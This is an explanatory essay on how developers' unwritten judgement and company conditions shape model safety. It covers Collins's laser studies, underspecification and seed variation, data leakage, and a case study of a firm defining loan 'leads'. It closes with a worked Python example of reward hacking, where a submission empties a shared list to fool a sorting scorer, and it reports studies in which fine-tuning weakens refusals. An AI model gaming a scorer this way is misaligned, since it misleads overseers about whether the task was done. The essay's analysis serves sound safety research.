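# How AI developers' tacit knowledge and organisations affect the safety of the models they build

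## Tacit knowledge and the decisions that go into a model

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses in skilled work but has not written down, and perhaps cannot. Cooks and surgeons have it, and so do the engineers who build artificial intelligence (AI) models. An AI model gets its behaviour from training, in which a computer adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers to improve a score on a large set of examples or tasks. Developers choose the examples, the score, the training settings, the tests and when to release the model. No specification settles all of these modelling decisions, and developers make many of them using intuition they picked up from earlier projects and colleagues.

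Developers also make these decisions within a company, whose incentives, deadlines, staffing, division of labour and culture (its organisational context) affect what they notice, have time to check and are willing to say aloud. Whether any of this changes how safely the finished model behaves is an empirical question, and it is hard to study because nobody recorded the knowledge involved.

### What skilled people know and do not write down

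The idea of tacit knowledge goes back to the physical chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who started from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell" in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). The sociologist Harry Collins distinguished three kinds in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone made the effort. Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and a newcomer acquires it by taking part in the community's life, much as a child acquires a language.

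Collins began his work on tacit knowledge by studying seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to (*The TEA Set*, Collins, 1974). A Canadian defence laboratory had announced this gas laser in 1970. It ran at atmospheric pressure, when nobody else had got far above half of that. The device was small and fairly cheap, and someone who had already built the simple version could build another in a few days. Published articles described it, yet nobody Collins spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports. The laboratories that got a laser working had visited or telephoned people who already had one, or had hired someone from such a laboratory, and one visit was often not enough.

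Some of this was secrecy. The universities were competing, and one scientist told Collins that he always told the truth, but not the whole truth. But the laboratories with working lasers also did not fully understand them. One laser's success depended on the inductance of a transformer, which people at the time thought insignificant. For another design, the source laboratory supplied equations for the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One British laboratory found this impossible. Another filed the electrodes roughly to shape using templates, and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that comparing notes could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000. A further group built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, but they could not get it to run and gave up.

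The study is small and covers one device, and Collins did not claim that building it from written sources alone was impossible. But even a later article with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers was not quite enough, and an American laboratory that used it began by phoning its authors. In his book *Changing Order* (1985), Collins added that no scientist succeeded when the informant was a "middle man". This matters for any organisation where one team hands its work to the next.

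Nearly forty years after his first study, Collins judged in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that much of what the laser builders knew was relational, meaning that they could have written it down if they had wanted to or had realised that the other side needed it. He calls it mismatched salience when the expert does not think to mention a detail and the learner does not know to ask. His earlier paper *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001) lists other reasons why knowledge stays unwritten. Experts conceal tricks, or journals lack the space for them. People can point at some things but not put them into words. Some habits matter without anyone realising it, and visitors copy them without noticing. Nobody knows how to explain some abilities, such as forming a grammatical sentence.

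The case in that paper concerned how long a sapphire crystal rings. A Moscow team had reported very long ringing times for about twenty years before anyone in the West matched them. The match came in Glasgow in June 1999, with a member of the Moscow team at the bench. The two groups had exchanged visits a year earlier and failed to get the result, but the Glasgow physicists came away believing it because they had watched how carefully the Russians worked. Personal contact passed on confidence as well as technique. The confidence was deserved in this case, but personal contact doesn't guarantee that it will be.

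The distinction matters for making models safer because better documentation can, at least in principle, capture relational knowledge but not, as far as anyone can foresee, collective knowledge. Collins gives the example of a master baker. A machine can take over much of the baker's work, but the judgement of how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable comes from the community that eats bread. Deciding that a model is good enough to release seems to require much the same kind of judgement.

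### From objective to release

*Towards a Non-Ideal Methodological Framework for Responsible ML* (2024), a study based on interviews with 22 machine-learning practitioners, divides the work into data management, model learning, model verification and model deployment. Before any of these stages, a team chooses what the model is for. In a hypothetical supermarket self-checkout that identifies loose fruit from a camera image, each stage contains a judgement that the team could easily leave undocumented.

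1. Objective: is mistaking a lemon for a lime as bad as mistaking a lemon for a melon? If nobody raises the question, the training software's default will probably count the two errors as equal.
2. Data: some of the photographs are blurred. Somebody decides whether blur is rubbish to delete or simply what a busy Saturday looks like.
3. Training: the error falls steadily, jumps, and falls again. An experienced engineer looks at the curve and decides whether that was a harmless wobble or a bug.
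4. Testing: the team cannot try every condition, so it tries the ones that somebody thought of.
5. Release: the model names the fruit correctly 96 times in 100, and a manager calls that enough.

To engineers, a hyperparameter is a training setting chosen by people or a search procedure rather than learned by the model, such as the learning rate, which controls how large each adjustment to the model is. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (De Unánue and Sobrino, 2026) extends the term to decisions about which cases to include, how to fill in missing values, which data sources to use and how often to retrain. It treats robustness and fairness as properties of that whole pipeline, so a decision about missing values deserves as much scrutiny as a learning rate. This seems right, but the records of these decisions are uneven. The learning rate is usually in a configuration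 file, while the reason for deleting blurred photographs from a dataset, for example, may be known only to the person who deleted them.

### Robustness and distribution shift

Robustness here means how well a system keeps behaving acceptably in conditions that differ from those its developers trained and tested it in, including under attack. Researchers do not agree on a definition, and *A.I. Robustness*, a survey of the field by Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022), found the notion ill-defined. The general definition they report is narrower than the one used here. It covers only how insensitive a model's performance is to errors in its parameters, the internal numbers set during training. Most of the work they reviewed concerns either adversarial robustness, which deals with inputs that an attacker has deliberately altered, or natural robustness, which deals with conditions that arise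 without an attacker, such as grain in a photograph taken in poor light. They give an example of each from Tesla's driving software. Stickers on the road fooled Autopilot, and the Full Self-Driving system mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light.

Many natural failures come from distribution shift, a difference between the data developers built a model on and the data it receives in use. Suppose the team photographed its fruit in a bright test kitchen, but the shop has yellow lamps and customers leave their apples in plastic bags. The fruit is the same but the images differ, which *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), another survey, calls covariate shift. The shop then starts selling persimmons, for which the model has no label. This is a semantic or concept shift. The model should still identify the bagged apples, but it should decline to identify a persimmon and call a member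 of staff. If the team planned only for bags, the checkout would identify persimmons as tomatoes with high confidence.

Practitioners are familiar with models that work in testing and then fail in use. In *Responsible AI in the Software Industry* (2024), an interview study, one participant described a machine that worked in testing but failed on the day of a presentation. At a 2023 roundtable on how to deal with such failures, researchers in medical machine learning could not agree on which robust modelling method to prefer, according to *Recent Advances, Applications, and Open Challenges in Machine Learning for Health* (2024). They thought it feasible to measure how far two datasets diverge, but much harder to interpret the divergence. Their only unanimous opinion was that practitioners must thoroughly understand how their training data compare with the population they mean to serve. That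 understanding depends on the judgement and tacit knowledge of people who know the particular setting.

### How an organisation could cause a failure

The claim that organisations affect the safety of models consists of four claims: an organisation sets working conditions, the conditions influence a decision, the decision gives the model some property, and the property causes a failure in use. In the supermarket case, the company promises to have the checkout ready for Christmas. Two engineers have three weeks and no permission to photograph in open shops. They delete the blurred pictures because doing so raises the test score. The resulting model is poor at recognising anything blurred or bagged, and in December it charges people for the wrong fruit.

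Each step is plausible, but the chain as a whole could still be false. The engineers might have deleted the pictures even with a year to spare. The deletion might have made no difference. A tester might have tried a plastic bag. Different methods also give evidence about different steps. An experiment can show that deleting blurred images makes a model worse in bad light, but not why anyone deleted them. Interviews can reveal the reason, if people remember and are candid. Incident reports work backwards from the failure, with hindsight.

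The laser builders knew at once if they had missed something, because their laser did not fire. Model builders can miss something and still get a good test score, because many different models can fit the same training and test data equally well, a situation called underspecification.

### Does a model belong to the organisation that made it?

De Unánue and Sobrino make an extreme version of the organisational claim. The third of their thirteen theses, radical contextuality, holds that a model depends on the organisation and the moment and is not transferable. They base this on feedback. When a prosecutor's office uses a model's scores to rank cases, the ranking determines which witnesses the office interviews and which evidence it analyses. Those choices change how the cases turn out, and the outcomes become the data for the next version. After a few rounds the model and the office have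 shaped each other, so the model may fail if it is moved to another office without checking that it is compatible.

De Unánue and Sobrino argue that foundation models transfer between organisations only at a low level. A foundation model is a large model that a developer trains once on broad data and that others then adapt to many tasks. Visual features, syntax and patterns of word use transfer, they say, but each new user has to rebuild the fit between the model, the organisation and the decisions it informs. They draw this distinction to answer the objection that foundation models transfer all the time, since thousands of organisations with little in common use the same few.

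The reply is only half convincing. Their definitions separate the model (the trained object) from the data product (the model together with its data pipeline, its monitoring and the people who act on its output). The thesis is that the model does not transfer, but the reply defends the claim that the data product does not. That claim is close to true by definition, since a data product includes an organisation's staff. "Low-level" also understates what people now get from a general-purpose assistant without retraining. Their theses cover only decision support in institutions such as government, courts and public health, and they concede that a programmatic paper lacks empirical grounding.

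A weaker claim still holds, and it may matter more for safety. De Unánue and Sobrino point out that a foundation model reflects its developers' choices, starting with which texts they included and left out. If so, transfer spreads the consequences of those choices. A misjudgement in the fruit checkout affects only one supermarket chain, but one made by a developer of foundation models could affect everyone who builds on the model.

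### Who has studied the people who build models

Until recently, hardly anyone had studied how machine-learning practitioners deal with robustness. In July 2022, Tocchetti and colleagues searched four publication databases, collected about 100,000 records, and narrowed them to 560 papers for analysis, of which they summarised 380. They describe practitioners as conspicuously absent from the literature. Researchers had interviewed practitioners about fairness and about explaining a model's outputs, but Tocchetti and colleagues knew of no study of the gap between research and practice for robustness. The closest was an interview study by Shankar and colleagues on running models in production. The survey excluded papers that needed specialist knowledge of a field such as health care, so it could have missed work there.

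Two of the researchers who wrote the survey later did some of the missing work. In *Faulty or Ready?*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023) gave 18 practitioners a scenario about failures in computer-vision models and found that they handled the failures in very different ways. Since then, researchers have mostly studied related questions. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) covers people who build products on AI models. When asked about "AI safety", they consistently talked about concrete faults in their own software, such as invented facts, privacy leaks and unreliable output. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026) draws on interviews with 16 practitioners in nine organisations, a sample deliberately weighted towards automated driving and other safety-critical systems.

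*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) is the closest recent work on robustness itself. It surveyed 128 people with mixed experience about 43 proposed requirements for robustness audits. Of the respondents, 42 had taken part in auditing or assessing robustness, and 29, fewer than one in four, had monitored it after deployment. This single sample is weak evidence about the industry as a whole, but it suggests that only a minority monitor robustness after deployment, even among people willing to answer a survey on robustness audits.

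So the 2022 gap has narrowed but not closed. Interviews and surveys record what people say about their work, but they cannot establish that a particular decision made a particular model more fragile. Collins pointed out another weakness of these methods in 1974, which is that asking people directly where their tacit knowledge came from treats it as a piece of information they remember receiving. He learned more by touring the laboratories and comparing their lasers.

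## Why models with equal test scores can behave differently in use

Developers usually test a model on examples held back from training. The score is a good guide to how the model will do on more examples of the same kind. It is a much poorer guide to how the model will behave in other situations, because models with the same score can work in different ways. Developers' judgement influences which of these models they end up with, because the score doesn't distinguish between them.

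### Two chest-scan models

Suppose a hospital trains two models to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and tests both on 1,000 of its own cases. Each gets 900 right. The standard error, which measures how much a score typically varies by chance with the choice of cases, is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about 1 percentage point. So each model's true accuracy on this hospital's patients is probably between 88% and 92%, and the scores are no reason to prefer either model.

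The first model's output depends mostly on the lungs, while the second's depends heavily on a small mark that the hospital's portable scanner prints in the corner of the image. Staff use that scanner for patients too ill to leave the ward, who have pneumonia more often than other patients, so the mark is a fairly good predictor of pneumonia. A second hospital, whose scanners print no such mark, then starts using both models. There the first model scores 88% and the second 55%.

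Testing on more cases from the same hospital would not have helped. With 100,000 cases, the standard error would shrink to about 0.1 point, and both models would still score 90%. The team might notice that the models misdiagnose different patients, but that doesn't show which model will fail at other hospitals. Computing separate scores for ill patients without the mark and healthy patients with it could expose the flaw, but someone has to suspect the mark first. A radiographer could quickly raise that suspicion because they know things from outside the test data, such as when the portable scanner is used and that other hospitals use different machines.

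The hospital is invented, but Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, describes a similar case from research by DeGrave and colleagues on detecting Covid from X-rays. The Covid-negative images came from one public dataset and the positive ones from another, so a model could score very well partly by picking up differences between them, such as the amount of space above the patient's shoulders.

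*Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data* (Groh, 2022) argues that human intuition can identify many of these dangers, while automatic explanations of a model's output often fail to reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected. But people also miss some dangers. Groh cites researchers who, like the laser builders, closely followed a published procedure and got a slightly different result. They built new test sets for two standard image collections, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The accuracy of existing models fell by 3% to 15% on these, apparently because of subtle changes in the images that the researchers could not identify.

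### A definition

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, looked for underspecification in training pipelines for images, language and medicine. They do not fix how close two models' scores must be to count as equal. With a margin ε, the set of equally good models is

F*(ε) = { f in F : R_P(f) ≤ R_P(best) + ε }

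F is the set of models that the pipeline could return. R_P(f) is the average error of model f on data like its training data, and R_P(best) is the lowest such error in F. F*(ε) is the set of models in F whose R_P is within ε of R_P(best), where ε is a difference too small for the developers to care about. R_Q(f) is the average error of model f under changed conditions, such as those at the second hospital. Underspecification is a practical problem when R_Q varies a lot among the models in F*(ε). Both chest-scan models have an R_P of 10%, but R_Q is 12% for one and 45% for the other. If the pipeline selects models only by R_P, which of the two it returns is arbitrary.

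Even in a model with only two unknowns, different values can fit the same data equally well but give different predictions. D'Amour and colleagues use a textbook model of an epidemic, where β is the rate at which infected people transmit the disease and D is the number of days they stay infectious. Early on, cases grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts can be used to estimate this difference but not β and D separately. For example, β = 0.6 with D = 2.5 and β = 0.3 with D = 10 both give growth of 0.2 a day, but about 6% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic and about 30% at the peak of the second. In the simulation by D'Amour and colleagues, the predicted peak depended on the starting value of D in the computer's search, and predictions could differ by orders of magnitude. Epidemiologists address this by using other evidence, such as data on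 how the virus behaves in patients.

When a pipeline is underspecified, some of the models that score equally well lack a given fault, so developers can avoid it without lowering the score. In other cases, the test score conflicts with the behaviour that developers want. One skin-cancer model relied on ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink may reflect information that the photograph doesn't otherwise contain, so a model that ignored it would score worse. Retraining on the same data would not fix this, because every high-scoring model would use the ink, so the developers would need different data.

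### Changing only the random seed

Training normally begins from random internal numbers and presents the examples in random order. A number called the seed determines both, so developers can retrain a model changing only the seed. D'Amour and colleagues did this 50 times with ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. They also made 30 versions of BiT, a larger classifier, that shared most of their training and differed only in the randomness of the last stage.

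They then ran stress tests, which check one particular behaviour under changed conditions. Some used the ordinary test photographs with the highest of five levels of artificial damage. Another used ObjectNet, a set of new photographs of objects in varied settings and positions. The table shows the average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between retrained models in brackets.

| Test | ResNet-50 (50 models) | BiT (30 models) |
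|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet test | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The random seed matters for some changes in conditions and hardly at all for others. The 50 ResNets had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, but on pixelated ones their accuracy varied more than twenty times as much, with the best and worst about 10 points apart. Picking the model with the best ordinary score would not have helped, because that score had no detectable correlation with accuracy on pixelated images. The models differed much less when brightness changed, and only modestly on ObjectNet. For BiT, the ordinary score was a fair guide to the ObjectNet score, with a correlation of 0.47.

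The medical results are more worrying but come from fewer models. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease. The versions' accuracy varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). The evidence from ten versions of a skin-disease model is weaker, because accuracy seemed to vary by more than chance for only one skin type, and D'Amour and colleagues call that result exploratory.

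They also trained 15 versions of a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records, varying the random seed and the type of network. All 15 had similar scores on the ordinary test. The researchers then shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. These changes should have made little difference if the predictions depended only on the patient's body. The scores fell and varied more between models, and two models that differed only in their seed mostly changed their decisions about different patients. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained without the time stamps matched the original's score on the ordinary test, so the model did not need them to score well.

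BERT, an early language model, gave a similar result. Developers usually train a language model at length on general text (pretraining), then more briefly for a particular purpose (fine-tuning). D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. But the correlation between their answers and the share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier researchers had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across entirely different types of model.

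### When people's choices vary

Developers don't use judgement to pick a random seed, but the seed experiments show that the test score leaves much of a model's behaviour undetermined, so every other choice developers make could also affect it. D'Amour and colleagues conjecture that varying the learning rate, the representation of the data and other conventions would reveal a far larger set of models that score equally well.

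In one experiment, D'Amour and colleagues varied a choice that geneticists make when they predict a trait from DNA. Many genetic variants almost always occur together, so geneticists group these and keep one from each group. The researchers built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure from different selections of variants, using mostly British participants in the UK Biobank, a large health study. The predictors did about equally well on other British participants, but their performance varied far more on non-British ones. Performance on one group was only weakly correlated with performance on the other (a rank correlation of 0.135). The standard rule for choosing variants did slightly better than random selection on the British group and no better on the non-British group.

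A multiverse analysis studies such choices by training a model for every defensible combination of them. If the chest-scan team had three reasonable ways to crop an image, three ways to treat blurred images, three resolutions and three learning rates, it would train 81 models. *One Model Many Scores* (2023) applies the method to measures of fairness and includes choices about how to evaluate the model as well as how to prepare the data. The aim is to identify the decisions that affect the fairness measures so that people can examine those decisions more closely.

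Some choices, such as the learning rate, can take any value, so *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022) tests a sample of combinations and uses a statistical model to estimate results for the rest. It revisits a published comparison of optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training, and finds that conclusions about which optimiser is better depend heavily on the learning rate. A team that is better at tuning one optimiser than another could therefore draw the wrong conclusion in good faith.

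The method is limited because people still decide which options are defensible. If nobody had thought of covering up the scanner mark, a multiverse of 81 models would not have shown whether doing so made a difference. The method also multiplies the cost of training, which is tolerable for a small model but hardly for a very large one.

Some choices are mistakes that inflate the score. One is data leakage, where training or testing includes information that the model won't have in use. Suppose 300 of the hospital's 1,000 test X-rays belong to patients whose other X-rays are in the training data, and the model gets all 300 right because it has picked up features of those patients. It then needs to get only 600 of the other 700 right (86%) to score 90% overall.

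Leakage is common in published research. Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews from many fields in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022). Reviewers found faults in all 62 radiology papers they examined, 48 of 71 in clinical epidemiology, 53 of 100 in neuropsychiatry and 11 of 58 in software engineering. The reviews covered different fields and looked for different faults, so these figures can't be combined into a rate for machine learning as a whole, but they show that trained researchers often get an inflated score without noticing. Leakage makes a model's score wrong, whereas an underspecified model's score is accurate but incomplete. Someone who knows how the data was put together is the most likely to catch either problem.

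### Recent results on language models

Researchers have since run similar experiments on the kind of language model that powers chatbots, though mostly on small ones. The most reassuring results are in *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which compares ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million internal numbers. Accuracy at each size was largely the same across seeds, except in two runs of the largest model whose training error had spiked. Individual answers were less consistent. On two sets of science questions, models of the same size agreed only moderately, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

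Fine-tuning can produce larger variation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes rerunning a single fine-tuning recipe, changing only the random seed. On a test of 1,000 questions, luck in the choice of questions accounts for about 3.4 points either way, and the variation between training runs was roughly twice as large. The standard error in the hospital example therefore covers the uncertainty about how one finished model would do on other patients, but not how much the results would vary if the team ran the same recipe again.

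Repeating the same training can also change how safely a model behaves. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned a small Llama model on harmless questions and answers with five different seeds, then gave each version 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, one version complied with 73% of them and another with 82%. Some of that gap comes from randomness in generating the answers. Fraser and colleagues did not match the models on an ordinary test score, so their result is evidence of instability but not, strictly, of underspecification. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, found that repeating pretraining on the same data changed which harmful prompts a model failed to refuse after safety training.

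The closest parallel to the two chest-scan models is *Similar Models Learn Differently*, in which Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) varied the text a model sees last in pretraining, a choice developers really make. The researchers made six copies of a partly trained model and trained each on another 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from a different source. All six then got the same fine-tuning, which included refusing harmful requests. Afterwards they scored within about a point of one another on refusals, following instructions and general ability, so a developer would have treated them as interchangeable.

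Lu and colleagues then trained the copies further on people's or other models' preferences between answers, a routine step that here had nothing to do with safety. The refusal rate fell by 32 points in the copy that had finished pretraining on ordinary web text, and by 24 points in the copy that had finished on text about safety. When the researchers instead rewarded these two copies for solving arithmetic problems, the rates fell by 17 and 6 points respectively, although both copies learned the arithmetic equally well. Putting the safety text before a batch of web text, rather than last, removed most of the protection.

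This experiment tested the models after further training rather than on unfamiliar input, but the problem for developers is the same. However, the copy with the safety text also refused more harmless requests. Its protection shrank from 9 points to about 3 when the final text amounted to 0.1% of the earlier training text instead of 1%, and results varied so much between seeds that the 3 points could be noise. At about 0.01%, the protection nearly vanished. A short final batch of text would therefore probably do little to a model already trained on trillions of tokens. The pretraining experiments described here all used models with about a billion internal numbers or fewer, so it is unclear how much the largest commercial models would vary between runs.

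### When choices make little difference

Models built with different methods can also make similar predictions. *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, which asked 160 teams to predict six outcomes, including school grades and eviction, around a child's fifteenth birthday. All the teams had the same data on several thousand American families. They used many different methods but made similar predictions, and even the best were only slightly more accurate than a simple model with four variables. The size of an error depended mainly on the family and only weakly on the technique.

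This is good evidence against the idea that modellers' choices always matter. But the families used for testing came from the same study as those used for training, so the Challenge measured R_P, not R_Q. The data also contained little that could predict the outcomes, so most sensible models would make predictions close to the average.

*WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for testing models under realistic changes in conditions, is a more direct challenge because retrained models' scores varied only slightly more under changed conditions than under familiar ones. The standard deviation averaged 2.6 points under changed conditions and 2.0 under familiar ones, excluding two datasets where the changed-condition score came from a small subgroup. The difference may be small because each dataset includes training data from several sources and a separate set of examples from changed conditions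 that developers can use to choose a model.

The same approach would have helped the hospital. With X-rays from five hospitals and five kinds of scanner, the mark would have been a much weaker clue, and the model relying on it would probably have scored worse than the other model on the ordinary test, before anyone put it to use. But somebody would still have had to decide that scanners were worth varying.

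The choice among models with equal test scores matters most when the training data come from one source and contain several clues that point to the same answer there but to different answers in use. It matters little when use closely resembles the test, when the training data are varied enough that the clues do not always agree, or when there is not much to learn. A developer cannot tell which of these situations applies from a single model's score of 90%. Training several models and comparing them under changed conditions can help, and *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) proposes a method for finding models that have similar ordinary scores but behave differently elsewhere. It also warns that a model may do well under changed conditions by accident, so one good stress-test result on one model is weak evidence that its developers chose well.

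## Deciding what the model is trained to do

Training adjusts a model to improve a score, so someone must first express what the organisation wants as a quantity a computer can calculate. If the score measures this poorly, the model can pass its tests and still do the wrong job, because developers usually test it against the same score.

### From an aim to a score

The supermarket with the fruit checkout wants its customers to pay the right amount. A computer cannot work that out from a photograph alone, so the team decides that the model should name the fruit. The team also has to decide how to count mistakes. Suppose that mistaking a lemon for a lime overcharges the customer by 5p, and mistaking it for a melon overcharges them by £2. In a week of testing, one model makes ten lime mistakes and another makes five melon mistakes. If every mistake counts equally, the second model looks twice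 as good, although it overcharges customers by £10 and the first by 50p.

Researchers call this work problem formulation. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) defines it as translating a real-world problem into a prediction task. In the paper's example, a bank wants creditworthy borrowers, so it trains a model to predict who will miss a payment. Whether someone misses a payment is a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for creditworthiness. The proxy is imperfect because a borrower who forgets a payment while in hospital counts the same as one who never meant to repay.

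A bad proxy is hard to detect by testing. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) discusses models that use arrests as a proxy for crime. If the police arrest members of some groups more readily than others, the training data and the test data contain the same error, and a high test score shows only that the model predicts arrests well.

### How one company defined a good lead

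Passi and Barocas also studied how a company formulated a problem. One of them worked as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce firm for six months in 2017 and conducted more than 50 interviews. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, sold car dealers the details of people who wanted a car loan but had poor credit or little credit history. CarCorp called these people leads, and a manager wanted to improve their "quality" so that dealers would keep buying.

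The business team agreed that a good lead was someone a dealer would lend to. Dealers had different rules, so the task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to approve them. But dealers had little incentive to tell CarCorp whom they had approved, and few did, so the data scientists concluded that they had too little data for matching.

The team turned to credit scores. CarCorp could not get exact scores from the credit bureaus without each person's consent, but it had approximate ranges for about a tenth of its leads. The ranges came from different suppliers and overlapped. For example, one supplier's might run from 476 to 525 and another's from 451 to 500. The business analysts proposed that the model predict only whether a person scored above or below 500, because market analysis and word of mouth suggested that dealers were much more likely to approve people who scored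 above 500. This meant the data scientist did not have to reconcile most of the ranges.

Too many people were in the 476–525 range, which straddles the threshold, and the models did barely better than chance. Adding free tax data did not help. The data scientist could not tell whether commercial credit data would help without buying it. The company decided not to buy it and halted the project two months later.

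The two formulations would have treated borrowers differently. Matching would have given almost everyone some chance of reaching a dealer. With the threshold, people with credit scores below 500 might have reached none, even though some dealers may have lent to such people before. Passi and Barocas do not think that matching is clearly fairer, since it would reproduce any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions. But nobody on the team explicitly debated the question. The choice came from the data they had, the cost of getting more and the convenience of two categories. The difficulty had originally been to define a good lead, but afterwards an analyst explained the failure as the difficulty of telling one kind of low credit score from another.

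This is good evidence that working conditions influence a modelling decision, because a researcher was present when the team made the decision. It is not evidence that the decision caused harm, because the model never went into use. Passi and Barocas chose this project because problem formulation was unusually visible in it, though they saw similar dynamics in several of the firm's other projects.

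### Assumptions that nobody examines

CarCorp's threshold depended on the assumption that a score above 500 means a dealer will lend. For *Talking About the Assumption in the Room*, Mothilal, Lalani and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 practitioners about how they identify and handle assumptions, and found that they mostly react to surprises. One technical lead described running basic checks, building the model, and going back to look for data leakage only when the results were better than expected. Another participant called the general attitude "innocent until proven guilty". This approach works for assumptions that make the model's score look odd, but it would not have caught the scanner mark in the chest-scan example, where 90% looked normal.

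Practitioners who did write down their assumptions often put them in change logs or lists, without the reasons. One reduced each assumption to a short, clear statement and later forgot the reasoning behind it. Formal procedures didn't necessarily help. A designer complained that a risk questionnaire would approve even a horrific system if the team wrote a plan for mitigating its risks. A data scientist who built on other companies' language models went straight to the technical documentation and treated the accompanying safety reports as "terms and conditions".

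Mothilal and colleagues propose recording each assumption together with the conclusion it is meant to support. At CarCorp, a record might have read: "We assume that dealers lend to people who score above 500, so sending them only those people will improve lead quality." Anyone who knew of loans to people with lower scores could then have objected. Such records would help with relational knowledge, but less with assumptions people do not know they hold. Direct questions also miss these assumptions, so the researchers also asked participants to analyse passages from the documentation of three language models. That exercise shows how practitioners interpret other people's assumptions, which may be easier than noticing their own.

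### Which properties come first

Most products need several properties, and improving one can make another worse. In *Industry Practitioners' Perspectives on AI Model Quality*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 15 practitioners from different companies to rate nine properties from 1 (not important) to 5 (critical). Correctness received a 4 or 5 from all 15, robustness from 12, and efficiency (speed and low running costs) from 11. Ten practitioners gave fairness a 1 or 2.

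The ratings suggest that practitioners consider robustness nearly as important as correctness. But Wang and colleagues conclude from practitioners' accounts that speed and cost are often fixed limits in real-time products, and that correctness is sacrificed to meet them. One participant said that more than 30% of users give up if a search takes longer than a second. In a survey, 50 other practitioners mostly agreed with this conclusion, giving it an average of 4.16 out of 5.

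The fruit checkout shows what a fixed limit can do to robustness. Suppose the supermarket allows one second per item, and the team has three models:

| Model | Ordinary fruit | Fruit in bags | Time per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 90% | 1.4 seconds |
| B | 94% | 70% | 0.5 seconds |
| C | 93% | 88% | 0.9 seconds |

Model A is too slow. If the team then chooses between B and C by their accuracy on ordinary fruit, it picks B, which is one point better than C on ordinary fruit but 18 points worse on fruit in bags. This selection rule leaves out fruit in bags, though nobody decided that bags don't matter.

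Regulation can change the order of priorities. Practitioners in finance rated being able to explain a decision as critical because they have to justify actions such as freezing a suspicious transaction. One of them also gave fairness a 5 because their company could face legal action if it gave women lower credit scores than men with similar histories. So the low ratings for fairness may partly reflect the products the other participants worked on. Wang and colleagues also claim that safety rules push developers of generative AI towards robustness, but the practitioner they cite works on financial fraud detection. The study found its first interviewees through personal contacts, and people close to a deadline do not always protect what they rate as important.

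### When the score is a program

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A set of tasks with its scoring program is called an environment. Developers train large language models in many environments, each of which turns an aim such as "write correct code" into a score.

Reward hacking happens when a model gets a high score in a way that the environment's author did not intend. Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts a list of numbers, and an engineer writes this scorer in the programming language Python:

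```
def score(submission, test_lists):
    passed = 0
    for numbers in test_lists:
        answer = submission(numbers)
        expected = sorted(numbers)
        if answer == expected:
            passed += 1
    return passed / len(test_lists)
```

For each test list, the scorer runs the model's function, sorts the list itself and compares the two answers. The engineer tries it with a correct function, which scores 1, and with one that returns the list unchanged, which scores close to 0. The scorer seems to work. Then the model submits this:

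```
def submission(numbers):
    numbers.clear()
    return numbers
```

The function empties the list and returns it. In Python, the function and the scorer share the same list, so the scorer computes the expected answer by sorting an empty list. The two answers match, and the function scores 1 without sorting anything. The engineer could fix this by moving the line that computes the expected answer above the line that runs the submission. Programmers who have had trouble with shared lists might spot the flaw at once, but nothing in the task description suggests it. The example adapts a flaw from EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which describes a plan to use easily hacked coding problems to test ways of monitoring and preventing reward hacking.

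Sorting is easy, so a model would have little need of the trick. But suppose the same flaw is in the scorer for a hard problem, where honest attempts succeed 20% of the time and the trick always works. In a simplified model with only these two strategies, each training step pushes the model towards the trick with a strength proportional to

p(1 − p) × (1 − 0.2)

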